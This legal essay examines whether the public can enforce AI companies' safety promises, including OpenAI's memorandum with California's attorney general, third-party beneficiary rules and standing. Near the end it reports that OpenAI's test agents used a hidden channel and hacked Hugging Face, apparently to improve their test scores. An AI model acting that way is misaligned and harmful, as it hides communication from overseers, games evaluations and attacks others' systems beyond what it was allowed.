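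None of these terms resembles the example clause. The committee can halt a release but has not promised to do so. A Californian could complain if OpenAI took that power away, but would struggle to identify a broken term if the committee approved a dangerous model. They might cite paragraph 5, which requires the Foundation's directors to act with care and in support of the mission. Paragraph 12 goes a little further by requiring OpenAI to continue taking measures to reduce risks to "teens and others", but almost any measure would satisfy it.

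### Could a Californian enforce it?

A patient injured because of an OpenAI model would almost certainly recover nothing under the memorandum, because section 313 bars damages and the memorandum has no term that lifts the bar. A Californian who sued only to make OpenAI keep its promises would avoid that bar, and could avoid the federal requirement of constitutional standing by suing in state court. But he would still have to pass the California Supreme Court's three-part test in *Goonewardene*.

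The first two parts of the test should not be difficult to meet. The public benefits if OpenAI handles safety properly, and protecting the public was plainly a motivating purpose for the attorney general. He said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions ensured "safety will be prioritized". The memorandum also emphasizes jobs and tax revenue, but safety need not have been the only purpose. The third part, whether a private suit fits the parties' objectives and reasonable expectations, would decide the case.

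Paragraph 5 contains the most helpful phrase for a Californian seeking to enforce the agreement. It says the Foundation's board owes duties to "the public beneficiaries of the NFP" (the non-profit). But the board owes these duties "in accordance with Delaware law", so the phrase seems to describe an existing duty rather than create a new right. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that under that law the attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", so paragraph 5 still relies on a public official to act for the public.

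OpenAI would rely on paragraph 23, under which the terms "shall apply only to the Parties". But the paragraph is headed "No impact on any other case", and the rest of the sentence preserves each party's rights in other transactions and litigation, which suggests that it was not written to exclude third parties. The parties had good reason to want those rights preserved, because Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its restructuring. Bloomberg's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) quotes his lawyer complaining two days after the agreement that the attorneys general could not "sanitize" the company's conduct. In *Doe v. Wal-Mart*, the court used a paragraph's heading to interpret it against the factory workers, and the same method would help the Californian here.

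The memorandum has no clause excluding third-party beneficiaries, though lawyers for the state and for OpenAI surely knew how to write one. That omission might help a third party sue under a private contract, but it helps less under a government contract, where the public needs wording that allows it to sue. The memorandum contains no such wording.

The other procedural terms are less revealing. Paragraph 24 sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, "to whose jurisdiction both Parties expressly consent". The drafters seem to have expected the parties to sue each other, but the clause does not limit who may bring a dispute. Under paragraph 27, the memorandum ends only if both parties agree in writing. OpenAI could argue that the public cannot have rights under an agreement that its two parties can cancel, much as Judge Comstock argued in *Lawrence v. Fox*. But the majority let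 Lawrence sue, and the parties to many contracts with recognised beneficiaries can also cancel them.

The Californian would also do best to choose carefully which promise to enforce. Paragraph 17 requires the company to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. The public receives the report directly, which under Prince's approach is a good sign that the public is an intended beneficiary. An order to publish would place little burden on OpenAI, and no one could use it to claim millions of dollars. The same is true of the promise to publish the Charter.

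He could add that Bonta might have political reasons to overlook a breach. The memorandum says OpenAI brings California more than a billion dollars a year in economic benefits. According to Obsolete, OpenAI executives had suggested to The Wall Street Journal that the company might leave the state if the restructuring failed. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said he had told Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if sued.

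OpenAI would answer that the people of California already have a representative in this contract. The words "on behalf of the People" make the public collectively the promisee, and an individual who sued would be competing with the official who negotiated on that person's behalf. The rest of the memorandum supports this reading. Senior people from the company must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee must be available twice a year. The Foundation must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it consents to certain changes, such as to the company's mission, and must pay for experts to help him review them. In September 2025, the two attorneys general also told OpenAI's board that safe deployment would be "required and enforced by our respective offices".

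OpenAI has the stronger argument. In *Martinez*, a class of about 2,000 certified residents could not enforce a promise of jobs, and the beneficiaries here are a much larger group, either 39 million Californians or all of humanity. The annual report would be the safest obligation for a judge to let the public enforce, but even there the public has less need to sue because the attorney general can demand the report himself.

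### The contract behind the committee's veto

The committee's approval right depends on the separate contract between the Foundation and the company. If the company released a model without approval, the Foundation could sue, but the committee is only part of the Foundation's board and would presumably need the board's backing. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. A decision to sue would therefore need votes from people who also direct the company.

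The Foundation has a financial conflict too. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held a 26% stake in the company, worth about $130 billion, when the restructuring closed. It will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee toward speed. The Foundation can also enforce its wishes without a lawsuit by replacing the company's directors, but the overlap between the boards weakens that threat as well.

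Bonta is not a party to the inner contract. He could enforce the memorandum if the Foundation never signed the inner contract or failed to give him a copy. If the company signed the contract and then ignored it, he could use his powers over charities to make the Foundation's directors protect the Foundation's rights. He could also argue that he is an intended beneficiary of the inner contract, because it exists to satisfy a term he negotiated and the Foundation must promptly send him any material amendment.

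A member of the public suing on this contract would have an unusual advantage because both parties are private, so section 313 and the presumption against the public would not apply. If Delaware law governs the contract, the public could also argue that it helps the Foundation meet an existing obligation, since the Foundation's directors owe duties to public beneficiaries. But the benefit would reach the public only through the committee's judgement, and outsiders cannot check whether the contract contains an exclusion clause because OpenAI has not published it. The memorandum defines the committee's right by OpenAI's practice before the restructuring, and the committee's authority by a September 2024 board document that OpenAI has not published either.

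### Delaware's statement

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, announced her terms on October 28, 2025. Most match California's, including the committee's power to halt releases and the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety issues. Her office's summary is clearer about the Charter than paragraph 4 is, because it describes the company as using the principles and not just publishing them. Only California obtained promises about OpenAI's headquarters and about charitable assets held in the state.

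Jennings instead issued a Statement of No Objection, which by its title is an official's decision and not an agreement between two parties. OpenAI made its commitments as a condition of that decision, so a court might still find an exchange of promises, but a member of the public would have to prove this before claiming to be a beneficiary. They would then have to meet Delaware's stricter test for beneficiaries. Jennings's office has already identified her as the representative of everyone the non-profit serves, and she told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

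### The first year

Kolter testified in May 2026, in Musk's case against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said it had delayed others by asking for more information, and that the company had not pushed back. His testimony is the best public evidence that the committee has real power, although he did not say which models it delayed or why.

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain assessed 20 commitments from the two states' agreements. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed it compliant on eight more. Three were "potentially noncompliant", one was partly met, one was uncertain and two were not yet due. The group found no definite breach. Outsiders can learn little about OpenAI's compliance. For the eight commitments presumed met, the group had no sign of a breach, but for several it also had no direct evidence of compliance.

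The most serious doubt concerned paragraph 8. Not For Private Gain argued that the escape of OpenAI's agents and their attack on Hugging Face called into question whether the company was putting safety first. The attack may well show poor judgement, but that would not prove a breach. A plaintiff would need evidence, most likely from board papers, that directors had weighed profits or some other forbidden interest.

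The group also saw no sign that the committee had its own staff, although paragraph 13 requires the company to provide the Foundation with the people and resources it reasonably needs. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the non-profit a "grantmaking organization". That description is hard to reconcile with the committee's intended power to overrule the company.

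OpenAI has since met one of the deadlines, set by paragraph 14, which gave the Foundation a year to have a second director who, like Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board. On September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had led alignment work at OpenAI and then advised the government's AI testing centre. He also joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the "bare minimum", which is accurate about the number of directors but undervalues Christiano's expertise.

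The first annual mission report appears to be late. Not For Private Gain had found none by September, and none seems to have been published by early December, more than 13 months after the restructuring. OpenAI could reply that "at least annually" does not set a date for the first report. Still, this promise is the easiest for an outsider to check, and it is about the best one for a Californian who wants to test his right to sue.

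OpenAI describes its structure as "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today" and defends the overlapping boards as a way to avoid fragmented governance. The Foundation credits the two attorneys general with helping to strengthen the framework.

Critics have so far taken their complaints to Bonta. In May 2026, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked him to revisit the deal and check whether OpenAI was complying, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The Sacramento Bee (2026) reported that the coalition also asked him to make OpenAI hand over documents on possible conflicts of interest. That November, Bonta sued the Foundation and the company in San Francisco, the forum named in the memorandum, over the Hugging Face attack. But the caption of the California Attorney General's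 *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, which he could have used without any contract.

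## Defences, remedies and changes to the contract

Even if a Californian persuaded a court that he was an intended beneficiary of OpenAI's memorandum, the contract that gave him a right would also limit it, and the two parties might be able to cancel that right before he heard of it. The same problems arise under the example clause, the AI company's promise to its investor about outside testing. From here on, we assume that the injured patient and the unharmed citizen are both intended beneficiaries of that clause.

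### The promise comes with its flaws

Under section 309 of the Restatement, a beneficiary has no right unless the promisor and promisee made a contract, and any flaw in how they made it counts against the beneficiary too. If the investor tricked the company into signing, the company can use that as a defence against the patient. Her right also shrinks or disappears if the contract later stops binding the company. The Illinois Supreme Court explained in *Olson v. Etheridge* (1997) that a beneficiary's right comes from a contract other people made, so the promisor may use any defence against the beneficiary that it could have used against the promisee. Section 309 is slightly more favourable to beneficiaries. If the investor owes the company $5 million under an unrelated lease, the company normally cannot subtract that debt from what it owes the patient.

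Many promises depend on a condition. In the Ninth Circuit's *Delta Mech., Inc. v. Garden City Grp., Inc.* (2014), manufacturers of defective water heaters had settled a class action by promising to pay approved plumbers for repairs if the owners followed a claims procedure. They paid one plumbing company, Delta, more than $3 million for nearly 24,000 jobs but withheld about $500,000 because some of its customers had not followed the procedure. The trial judge ruled that Delta was not a beneficiary because its right was conditional. The appeals court held that someone with a conditional right can still be a beneficiary, but can't collect until the condition is met. It sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether the customers had complied.

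The danger threshold is a condition of the same kind. If the new model is just below it, the company may release the model without a test, however worried its staff are. The patient would have to show that the model was above the threshold, and the company would hold most of the evidence.

The promisee's own breach can also defeat the claim. *Third-Party Beneficiaries*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a homeowner who hires a woodsman to cut down some trees so that a neighbour can enjoy the view. If the homeowner never makes the down payment, the neighbour cannot insist on the work. Williston, in *Non Performance By Promisee A Good Defence*, justifies the rule on the ground that the promisor has not received what he bargained for. (Samuel Williston was the main drafter of the first Restatement.)

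That is fair to the woodsman, but it produces an odd result for safety. If the investor agrees to provide $500 million in five instalments and stops after two, the company may be free of the whole contract, including its promise to test. The model is just as dangerous as before, and the people it threatens had no part in the dispute over money. The parties can avoid this by agreeing that the testing clause survives a default by the investor, but an investor has little reason to ask for a term that binds the company after the investor's own breach.

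Limits on liability also bind third-party beneficiaries. In *Consolidated Bathurst v. Rederiaktiebolaget Etc.* (1986), a federal court in Florida repeated the rule that a beneficiary "cannot accept the benefits and avoid the burdens or limitations of a contract". It held a beneficiary of an insurance contract to a term that meant it had to sue in Oslo. By the same logic, a term capping the company's total liability at $10 million would bind the patient. If the attack injured 5,000 people, the cap would leave $2,000 for each of them.

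Courts often apply arbitration clauses in the same way. In 2004, the Tennessee Supreme Court's *Larry Benton v. The Vanderbilt University* sent a man to arbitration because he was suing a hospital under its contract with an insurance company, and that contract required arbitration. The Florida court cited an earlier case in which a beneficiary had to arbitrate even though it said it had not known about the clause. Arbitration is usually private, so the patient might win compensation without any public finding about what the company did. She may be able to keep other claims in court. The Tennessee Supreme Court's *Wade Harvey ex rel. Alexis Breanna Gladden v. Cumberland* (2017) considered whether a trust beneficiary had to arbitrate against an investment broker, and limited its answer to claims that seek to enforce the broker's contract.

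### What a raised risk is worth

Contract damages are meant to put the plaintiff in the position she would have been in if the contract had been performed, and she must prove her loss with reasonable certainty. Damages work well when a lender sues over an unpaid loan, but they are a poor remedy for a citizen who sues over an AI company's safety promise before she has suffered any loss.

Suppose that releasing the untested model creates a one-in-10,000 chance of an attack that costs each of 340 million Americans $10,000. Each person's expected loss from the release is then one dollar. A court would be unlikely to award the citizen his dollar, because the loss may never happen and nobody can prove the odds. He would probably receive nominal damages, a token sum that recognises the breach. Even if courts awarded damages for increased risk, hardly anyone would sue over a dollar.

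If the attack happens, it will cause $3.4 trillion in losses, which a company worth $500 billion cannot pay. At a one-in-10,000 chance of an attack, the company's expected loss is $50 million, while the public's is $340 million. A company that thought only about money would therefore take the danger too lightly, even if every victim had a perfect contract claim.

People who take precautions have a stronger claim. A hospital that spends $200,000 on emergency security because the company released its model untested can document that expense, and contract law usually lets a plaintiff recover the reasonable cost of limiting a loss. But the hospital would have to show that it needed the extra security because the company skipped the test, and it might have wanted protection from a tested model too.

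### Ordering the company to test

The citizen would do better to ask for specific performance, a court order to do what was promised. Under section 307, either the promisee or an intended beneficiary may seek this order if it is otherwise an appropriate remedy. Generally, damages must be inadequate and the promise must be definite enough to enforce. The weakness of the citizen's claim for damages helps him show that they would be inadequate. A court may still refuse the order if the burden of supervising it would outweigh the benefit.

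Williston, in *Grounds For Equitable Jurisdiction*, recommends that a promisee or beneficiary who sues should make the other a defendant alongside the promisor, so that the court hears all three. In the citizen's case, the investor would have to say whether it still wanted the test and, if not, why.

Timing would be a serious difficulty because an order is most useful before the release. The citizen would need to know what the company was planning and persuade a judge to act within days. A judge could still order the company to withdraw the model after release if the company runs it on its own servers. But if the company has published the weights, other people will have copies, and an order to test the model would come too late to contain it, though the results might help people defend themselves.

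The wording matters even more, because many safety promises are about "reasonable" or "appropriate" safeguards, and courts may refuse to enforce an order in those terms. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, accused the company LabMD of protecting personal data badly and ordered it to set up a reasonable security programme. According to Justia's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), a federal appeals court was willing to assume that LabMD's carelessness had been an unfair practice, but it set the order aside. Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Concludes FTC Data Security Order Unenforceable* quotes the judges' complaint that the order held LabMD to "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness". The judges thought it would violate due process to punish a company for contempt of an order that did not tell it what to do.

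The judges also imagined the FTC trying to enforce the order. As Crowell & Moring's *Eleventh Circuit Reins in the Federal Trade Commission* describes it, the FTC would repeatedly fail to prove a violation and ask for a more specific order, until the trial judge was managing the company's security. *LabMD* concerned an agency's order, not a contract, but the worry about contempt applies to any order a court may punish someone for disobeying.

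Juries often decide whether somebody took reasonable care, but they do so after an accident, when they can look at what the defendant did and what went wrong. A judge who orders "reasonable safeguards" has to tell the company in advance which safeguards would comply with the order. A vague promise may therefore support the patient's claim for damages but be useless to the citizen, who wants to prevent the accident.

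The example clause is easier to enforce because a judge can determine whether an outside laboratory has tested the model. But a company might claim that a few hours of testing by a friendly laboratory is enough. Naming the laboratory, listing the tests and setting a minimum number of weeks would make such disputes much less likely. The contract would also need to state who measures whether the model has reached the danger threshold, and how. Otherwise, the parties could end up in a scientific dispute about whether the company had to test at all.

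### When the parties change their minds

A beneficiary's right vests when the parties can no longer cancel or change it without the beneficiary's consent. Section 311 of the Restatement contains the usual American rule. The promisor and promisee may change or cancel the promise by agreement unless the promise itself forbids it. They lose that power once the beneficiary, before being notified of the change, does one of three things:

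- materially changes position in justifiable reliance on the promise;
- sues on the promise;
- assents to it at the request of the promisor or promisee.

The first Restatement was more generous to people who received a promise as a gift. Under its section 142, a donee beneficiary's right vested as soon as the parties made the contract, unless they had reserved the power to change it. Creditor beneficiaries' rights vested only once they sued or relied on the promise. The second Restatement applied roughly the creditor rule to all beneficiaries.

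The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania refused to follow this approach in *Biggins v. Shore* (1989). Robert Biggins had sold his share of an estate agency to his partners. As part of the price, they agreed to pay $35 for each property sale the firm completed, to him for life and then to his wife, Marie, for her life. Three years later, he gave one of the partners a sealed memorandum to open when he died. It allowed them to pay $15 per sale to a school instead, for as little as three years. They chose to pay the school, and Marie sued.

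She won, because her right had vested when her husband signed the original contract. Justice Flaherty thought the newer rule, section 311, gave the parties no more freedom. Under the old rule they can reserve the power to change the contract, and under section 311 they can give that power up, so the rules differ only when the contract doesn't deal with the matter. Justice Papadakos dissented. He thought that ordinary people expect to be able to revise their own contracts, and that requiring an express term to give up that power makes them notice what they are giving away.

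The Illinois Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion in *Olson* and overruled an 1884 precedent. August Engelhaupt had promised Dean Etheridge to pay part of Etheridge's debt to four people who had sold Etheridge a tractor dealership. Engelhaupt later paid a bank instead, with Etheridge's approval. The court held that parties should be free to amend their contract as long as this does not harm an outsider who gave nothing for the promise. It sent the case back so the sellers could try to prove that they had relied on the promise, assented to it or sued in time.

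The choice between the rules probably matters less for AI contracts than it did for Mr Biggins, who wrote his memorandum without a lawyer. In the late nineteenth century, several states treated an ordinary life insurance policy as the beneficiary's property from the moment the insurer issued it. Insurers responded by rewriting their standard forms so that customers could change the beneficiary, a history Papadakos mentions in a footnote. If courts everywhere adopted Pennsylvania's rule, AI companies' lawyers would likewise rewrite their contracts to allow later changes.

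Under section 311, parties have cancelled promises fairly easily, including promises to a public body. In the Ninth Circuit's *Stanley v. Carr-Gottstein Properties* (2004), a developer had agreed with the city of Anchorage that the city could require it to provide road access to a neighbouring plot. The city later concluded that requiring this would be unconstitutional, and both sides asked the court to cancel their agreement. The plot's owners were accepted as beneficiaries, but they lost because they had neither relied on the agreement nor assented to it at anyone's request. If OpenAI's Foundation and California's attorney general cancelled their memorandum, a Californian who had merely approved of it without being asked would have no stronger objection than the landowners had.

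### Five dates

The rule is easiest to see with dates. Suppose the example clause has the following history:

- **March 1, 2027.** The company and the investor sign the contract. It is confidential and has no term about who may change the clause.
- **September 10, 2027.** Internal tests show that a new model is approaching the danger threshold.
- **October 1, 2027.** The investor agrees to drop the clause in return for extra shares.
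- **November 20, 2027.** The company releases the model, which is now over the threshold, without an outside test.
- **January 15, 2028.** A newspaper publishes the contract and the amendment, and the citizen reads both.

Under section 311, the citizen had a right for seven months and lost it on October 1 without ever knowing he had it. The company released the model after that date, so it broke no promise. Suing in January doesn't help him, because he found out about the amendment before he sued. The patient is in the same position if the attack on her hospital happens in December.

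The table shows several variations on the story. The Indiana column follows *Detroit Bank & Trust Co. v. Chicago Flame Hardening Co.* (1982), in which a federal court applied Indiana law. The last column assumes that a Pennsylvania court would treat the public as donees.

| What the outsider does | Section 311 | Indiana | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns of the clause and the amendment together on January 15, 2028 | Right lost on October 1 | Lost | Survives |
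| A hospital hears of the clause in June 2027 and switches to the company's models because of it in July | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| The clause leaks on October 20 but the amendment does not, and the hospital switches on November 5 | Survives, on the wording | Probably lost | Survives |
| A citizen who has seen a leaked copy sues on September 20 | Survives, if the suit is not premature | Survives, with the same doubt | Survives |

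The hospital that switches in November does so after the parties have dropped the clause. But under section 311 it matters whether the beneficiary relied before being notified of the change, so keeping the amendment secret would work against the company. The Indiana court asked instead whether the beneficiary had acted before the parties cancelled, and held that they could do so without giving notice first. Section 311's test seems fairer, since it gives companies a reason to announce that they are withdrawing a safety promise.

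A judge might dismiss the September lawsuit as premature, because at that point the company hasn't released anything or threatened to. It is unclear whether a dismissed suit would still stop the parties from dropping the clause. But by the time the company's plans are clear enough to sue over, the parties may already have signed the amendment.

A breach is not one of the events that end the parties' power to change the contract. The company could therefore try releasing the model first and then paying the investor to excuse the breach, though a court might well refuse to allow this if the breach had already hurt someone.

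Under the last part of section 311, a beneficiary whose right survives can claim whatever the promisee received for trying to cancel it. The hospital that switched in July could claim the investor's extra shares, up to the value of its own right. But if nobody relied, sued or assented in time, the investor keeps the shares, and the public gets nothing for losing a protection that was partly for its benefit.

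### Can everybody rely on a promise?

People cannot rely on a promise they have never heard of, so secrecy defeats most claims of reliance. Knowing about the promise may not be enough either. In the *Detroit Bank* case, three owners of an Indiana company had agreed in 1964 that the company would pay each man's widow $150,300 over fifteen years. In 1971, Marvin Scott gave up his wife's share for one dollar to help the company's finances. His wife, Roxanne, had known of the promise for years and had seen her sister-in-law receive the payments. When a lawyer asked whether she had made plans around it, she answered, "No, I forgot the whole thing," and she lost the case.

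Most members of the public would fail to show reliance, as they would under promissory estoppel, because merely feeling safer isn't a change of position. Reliance is more realistic for an organisation that records its decisions, such as a hospital whose board minutes show that it chose the model because of the outside tests. The reliance must also be justifiable, which is hard to show if the hospital had read the contract and knew the parties could amend it freely.

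One hospital's reliance might protect other people too. Section 311 refers to "the beneficiary", so rights seem to vest person by person, and the hospital's reliance would not give the citizen a vested right. But the company cannot test a model for the hospital alone, so if the hospital obtained an order to test, the whole country would benefit. The company could, however, pay the hospital to drop its claim.

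Under section 311, a beneficiary's assent counts only if the promisor or promisee asked for it, so a citizen who writes to the company unprompted to accept its promise does not qualify. The company could invite the public to register on a website, but only if it wanted to limit its own power to change the contract. Indiana may be more lenient, since its courts have traditionally let a beneficiary accept by giving notice. Under that rule, a consumer group that learned of the clause early could accept by letter on behalf of its members, but not on behalf of everybody.

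Roxanne Scott's lawyers also argued that the court should presume her acceptance. The judge found that the old Indiana cases protected children, who could not speak for themselves, and that Scott was a competent adult. A safety promise protects millions of children, so a lawyer could try the argument again for them. That would be a bold extension of the Indiana cases, which concerned a bequest, a completed gift and a trust, not a contract between two businesses.

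If the promise is only to people whom an untested model injures, nobody can identify those people until the injury occurs, and courts generally let the parties change a promise while its beneficiaries are unidentifiable. In a 1939 Kansas case, a car owner and its insurer had removed the cover for other drivers eight days before one of them hit a man. The driver had no vested right, because he was only a potential beneficiary until the crash. A promise to "the residents of California" avoids this problem, but the residents' rights still would not vest until they relied on the promise, sued or assented.

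### A promise not to amend

The parties can avoid these problems by agreeing not to change or cancel the clause without the beneficiary's consent. An old objection is that they could later agree to delete that restriction too. Cardozo wrote in 1919 that the people who make a contract can unmake it, and that a clause forbidding changes can be changed like any other.

That reasoning is sound when only the two parties have rights. Under section 311, however, the parties can include a term in the promise that makes any change to the beneficiary's right ineffective. The beneficiary's right is then secure from the beginning, and the parties cannot take it back by deleting the term. Every judge who wrote an opinion in *Biggins* either stated or assumed that parties could bind themselves in this way. A court that follows section 311 should therefore hold the company and the investor to the term,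 as long as it clearly covers amendments to itself.

The law in California is slightly less certain. Its civil code allows a beneficiary to enforce a contract "at any time before the parties thereto rescind it", with no stated exception for a contract that forbids rescission. But the Ninth Circuit quoted the code and also applied section 311 in *Karo v. San Diego Symphony Orchestra Association* (1985). An orchestra and a musicians' union had dropped a requirement to hold auditions for vacant chairs, and a percussionist who wanted to audition challenged the change. He lost because the agreement did not forbid changes and he had not relied on it. The decision suggests the result could differ if a contract did forbid changes.

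Consent is the harder problem for a class as large as the public. If changing the clause requires the agreement of 340 million people, the company can never change it, even to replace a laboratory that has closed or a threshold that new research has discredited. Few companies would sign such a clause, and it might not serve the public if they did. A ban only on changes that weaken the clause would be more acceptable, though the parties would then argue about what counts as weakening.

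The contract could also require a notice period, so that no change takes effect until 90 days after the company publishes it. If the company had published its October 1 amendment that day, the amendment could not have taken effect before December 30, and the November 20 release would have broken the promise. During the notice period, people could ask a court to order the company to test, and the company would have to explain publicly why it wanted to drop the clause. The parties would also have to make the notice period unamendable, or they could delete it the day before they dropped the clause.

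Even a right that the parties cannot amend remains subject to section 309. An investor who wanted to release the company from its promise could miss a payment, and the company could then treat the contract as over. A judge might call this a disguised amendment, but the citizen would have to prove that the investor and the company had planned it.

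## Suits by the public that do not rest on a contract

People who think an AI company is endangering them have mostly sued on grounds other than rights under somebody else's contract, because those rights are hard to win and the parties can easily cancel them. They have relied on laws about hacking, misleading business practices, public nuisance and the use of charitable assets, none of which requires a contract with the plaintiff. But most of these laws still require a private plaintiff to have lost something, and few make a company do what it promised.

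### What a federal court requires

Constitutional standing comes from Article III of the US Constitution, which lets federal courts decide only "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court set out the three requirements of injury, causation and redress in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). A future injury counts if it is "certainly impending" (*Clapper v. Amnesty International*, 2013) or, in some cases, if there is a substantial risk of it.

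The plaintiffs in *Clapper* were lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who feared that the government would intercept their calls with people abroad. Some had paid to travel to meet their contacts in person. The Court held that they could not create standing by spending money to avoid a speculative harm. A hospital that buys emergency security because an AI company has released an untested model could meet the same objection, even though it can document what it spent.

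A case against OpenAI failed at this stage in 2025. According to Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Hunt, a Hawaii resident and AI safety advocate, asked a federal court to stop OpenAI from offering its products in the state until it adopted safety measures. Hunt brought five claims under state law: three for defective products, one for public nuisance, and one under the public trust doctrine, which requires a government to look after certain resources for everyone. Hunt alleged harm to Hawaii's economy, culture and safety, and argued that specialised knowledge of AI safety gave Hunt a personal stake in the case.

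The judge dismissed the suit on September 17 because a person who knows more than others about a danger has not necessarily been injured by it. One precedent was *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), which held that a conservation group's long history of protecting such places was not enough to let it challenge a planned ski resort. The judge gave Hunt until October 8 to rewrite four of the claims but barred another attempt at the public trust claim, because that doctrine binds governments, not private companies.

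The Sierra Club later amended its complaint to say that its members hiked in the valley where the resort was planned. It is harder to see what similar injury an AI safety advocate could claim. Someone who lost money to a fraud committed with a model would have an injury, but it might support only a claim for compensation. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), police officers had choked a driver unconscious at a traffic stop. He could seek damages, but he could not ask a federal court to restrict chokeholds because he could not show that the police were likely to choke him again.

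The patient injured through an untested model could face the same difficulty if she asked a federal court to stop the next release. The citizen also wants that order but has not been injured.

### Is a broken promise an injury?

If a contract made the citizen an intended beneficiary, he could argue that breaking the promise was itself an injury to him. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) makes that argument harder. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, compared people's names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers, and wrongly marked 8,185 people in the lawsuit as possible matches. It sent the reports of 1,853 of them to businesses. A federal statute entitled all 8,185 to sue, but the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the other 6,332 lacked standing to claim damages for the false alerts, because nobody outside the company had seen them.

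The majority reasoned that Congress can create a right to sue but cannot turn a harmless violation into a concrete injury. The harm must bear "a close relationship" to one that American courts have traditionally recognised. The spread of a false terrorism alert, for example, bears such a relationship to defamation. The majority added that a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk of harm may support a request for an injunction (a court order to do something or to stop doing it) but not, on its own, a claim for damages.

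A claim for breach of contract might meet this test because courts have traditionally awarded at least nominal damages for a breach that causes the plaintiff no loss. The federal appeals courts are divided on the question. In *Carlsen v. GameStop* (2016), the Eighth Circuit held that a magazine subscriber had standing when he alleged that the publisher had shared his data in breach of its privacy policy, which was part of their contract. The Fifth Circuit also treated a breach of contract as a sufficient injury in 2022, after *TransUnion*. But in *Dinerstein v. Google* (2023), the Seventh Circuit held that a breach without actual harm was not enough. The plaintiff was a hospital patient whose anonymised records the University of Chicago had shared with Google for research on software that predicts medical outcomes.

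All three plaintiffs claimed under arrangements to which they or their families belonged. An AI company could argue that an uninjured citizen outside the arrangement has an even weaker claim to a traditional injury than these plaintiffs had, since English courts rejected suits by outsiders altogether in 1861 and American courts were still divided over them. The citizen could reply that a right to performance has the same value whoever holds it. That reply would probably fail in the Seventh Circuit, and the outcome in other circuits is uncertain.

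He would do better to sue in a state court, because Article III does not bind state judges. Justice Thomas noted in his *TransUnion* dissent that the ruling might simply send such cases to state courts. A company can often move a case from state to federal court, for instance when the parties come from different states. But if the plaintiff lacks constitutional standing, the federal judge must normally send the case back. The company therefore cannot use the lack of standing to end a case that began in a state court.

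Some states have adopted rules similar to the federal ones, but California has no general equivalent of Article III. Its legislature and voters have set separate requirements for different kinds of claim. The table shows the main ways to sue there.

| Route | Who may sue | Does it enforce a safety promise? | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Competition Law | Public prosecutors, and private plaintiffs who have lost money or property | Only indirectly, for instance if the promise misled people | An injunction or repayment; civil penalties in prosecutors' cases |
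| Public nuisance | Public officials, and private plaintiffs with a special injury | No | An end to the nuisance; damages for a private plaintiff |
| Charity law | The attorney general, the charity's directors and a few others | It enforces the charity's purpose | Return of assets, removal of directors or a halt to a transaction |
| SB 53 | The attorney general | Yes, if the promise is in the company's published framework | A civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |

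### LASST and the hack of Hugging Face

The largest test of these laws so far began in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could hack, without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. About 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, apparently to obtain data that would improve their test scores. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

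Hugging Face had the clearest right to sue, because California's computer-crime statute lets the owner of a hacked system bring a claim. But Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, filed the first suit, in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hugging Face is not a party and that LASST is not seeking damages.

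LASST sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The word "unlawful" allows a plaintiff to sue over a violation of another law, in this case the computer-crime statute. LASST also alleges that it is unfair for OpenAI to make everyone else bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST linked this allegation to a letter in which OpenAI and other technology companies had urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority.

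Until 2004, anyone could bring such a claim on behalf of the general public. California's voters then passed Proposition 64, which requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. LASST says it meets this requirement because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) is a good precedent for this argument. In that case, a doctors' association had spent staff time helping its members respond to an insurer's policy. California's highest court held that the staff time could count as a loss, provided the association had not spent it on the lawsuit itself.

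OpenAI could answer that responding to AI incidents is LASST's ordinary work, so the hack did not require it to use extra resources. The outcome may depend on what LASST's staff stopped doing in July and August, and whether they were already preparing to sue. LASST would have a weaker case in federal court. The US Supreme Court held in 2024 that a group of doctors who opposed the rules on an abortion drug could not "spend its way into standing" by paying for research and advocacy against those rules.

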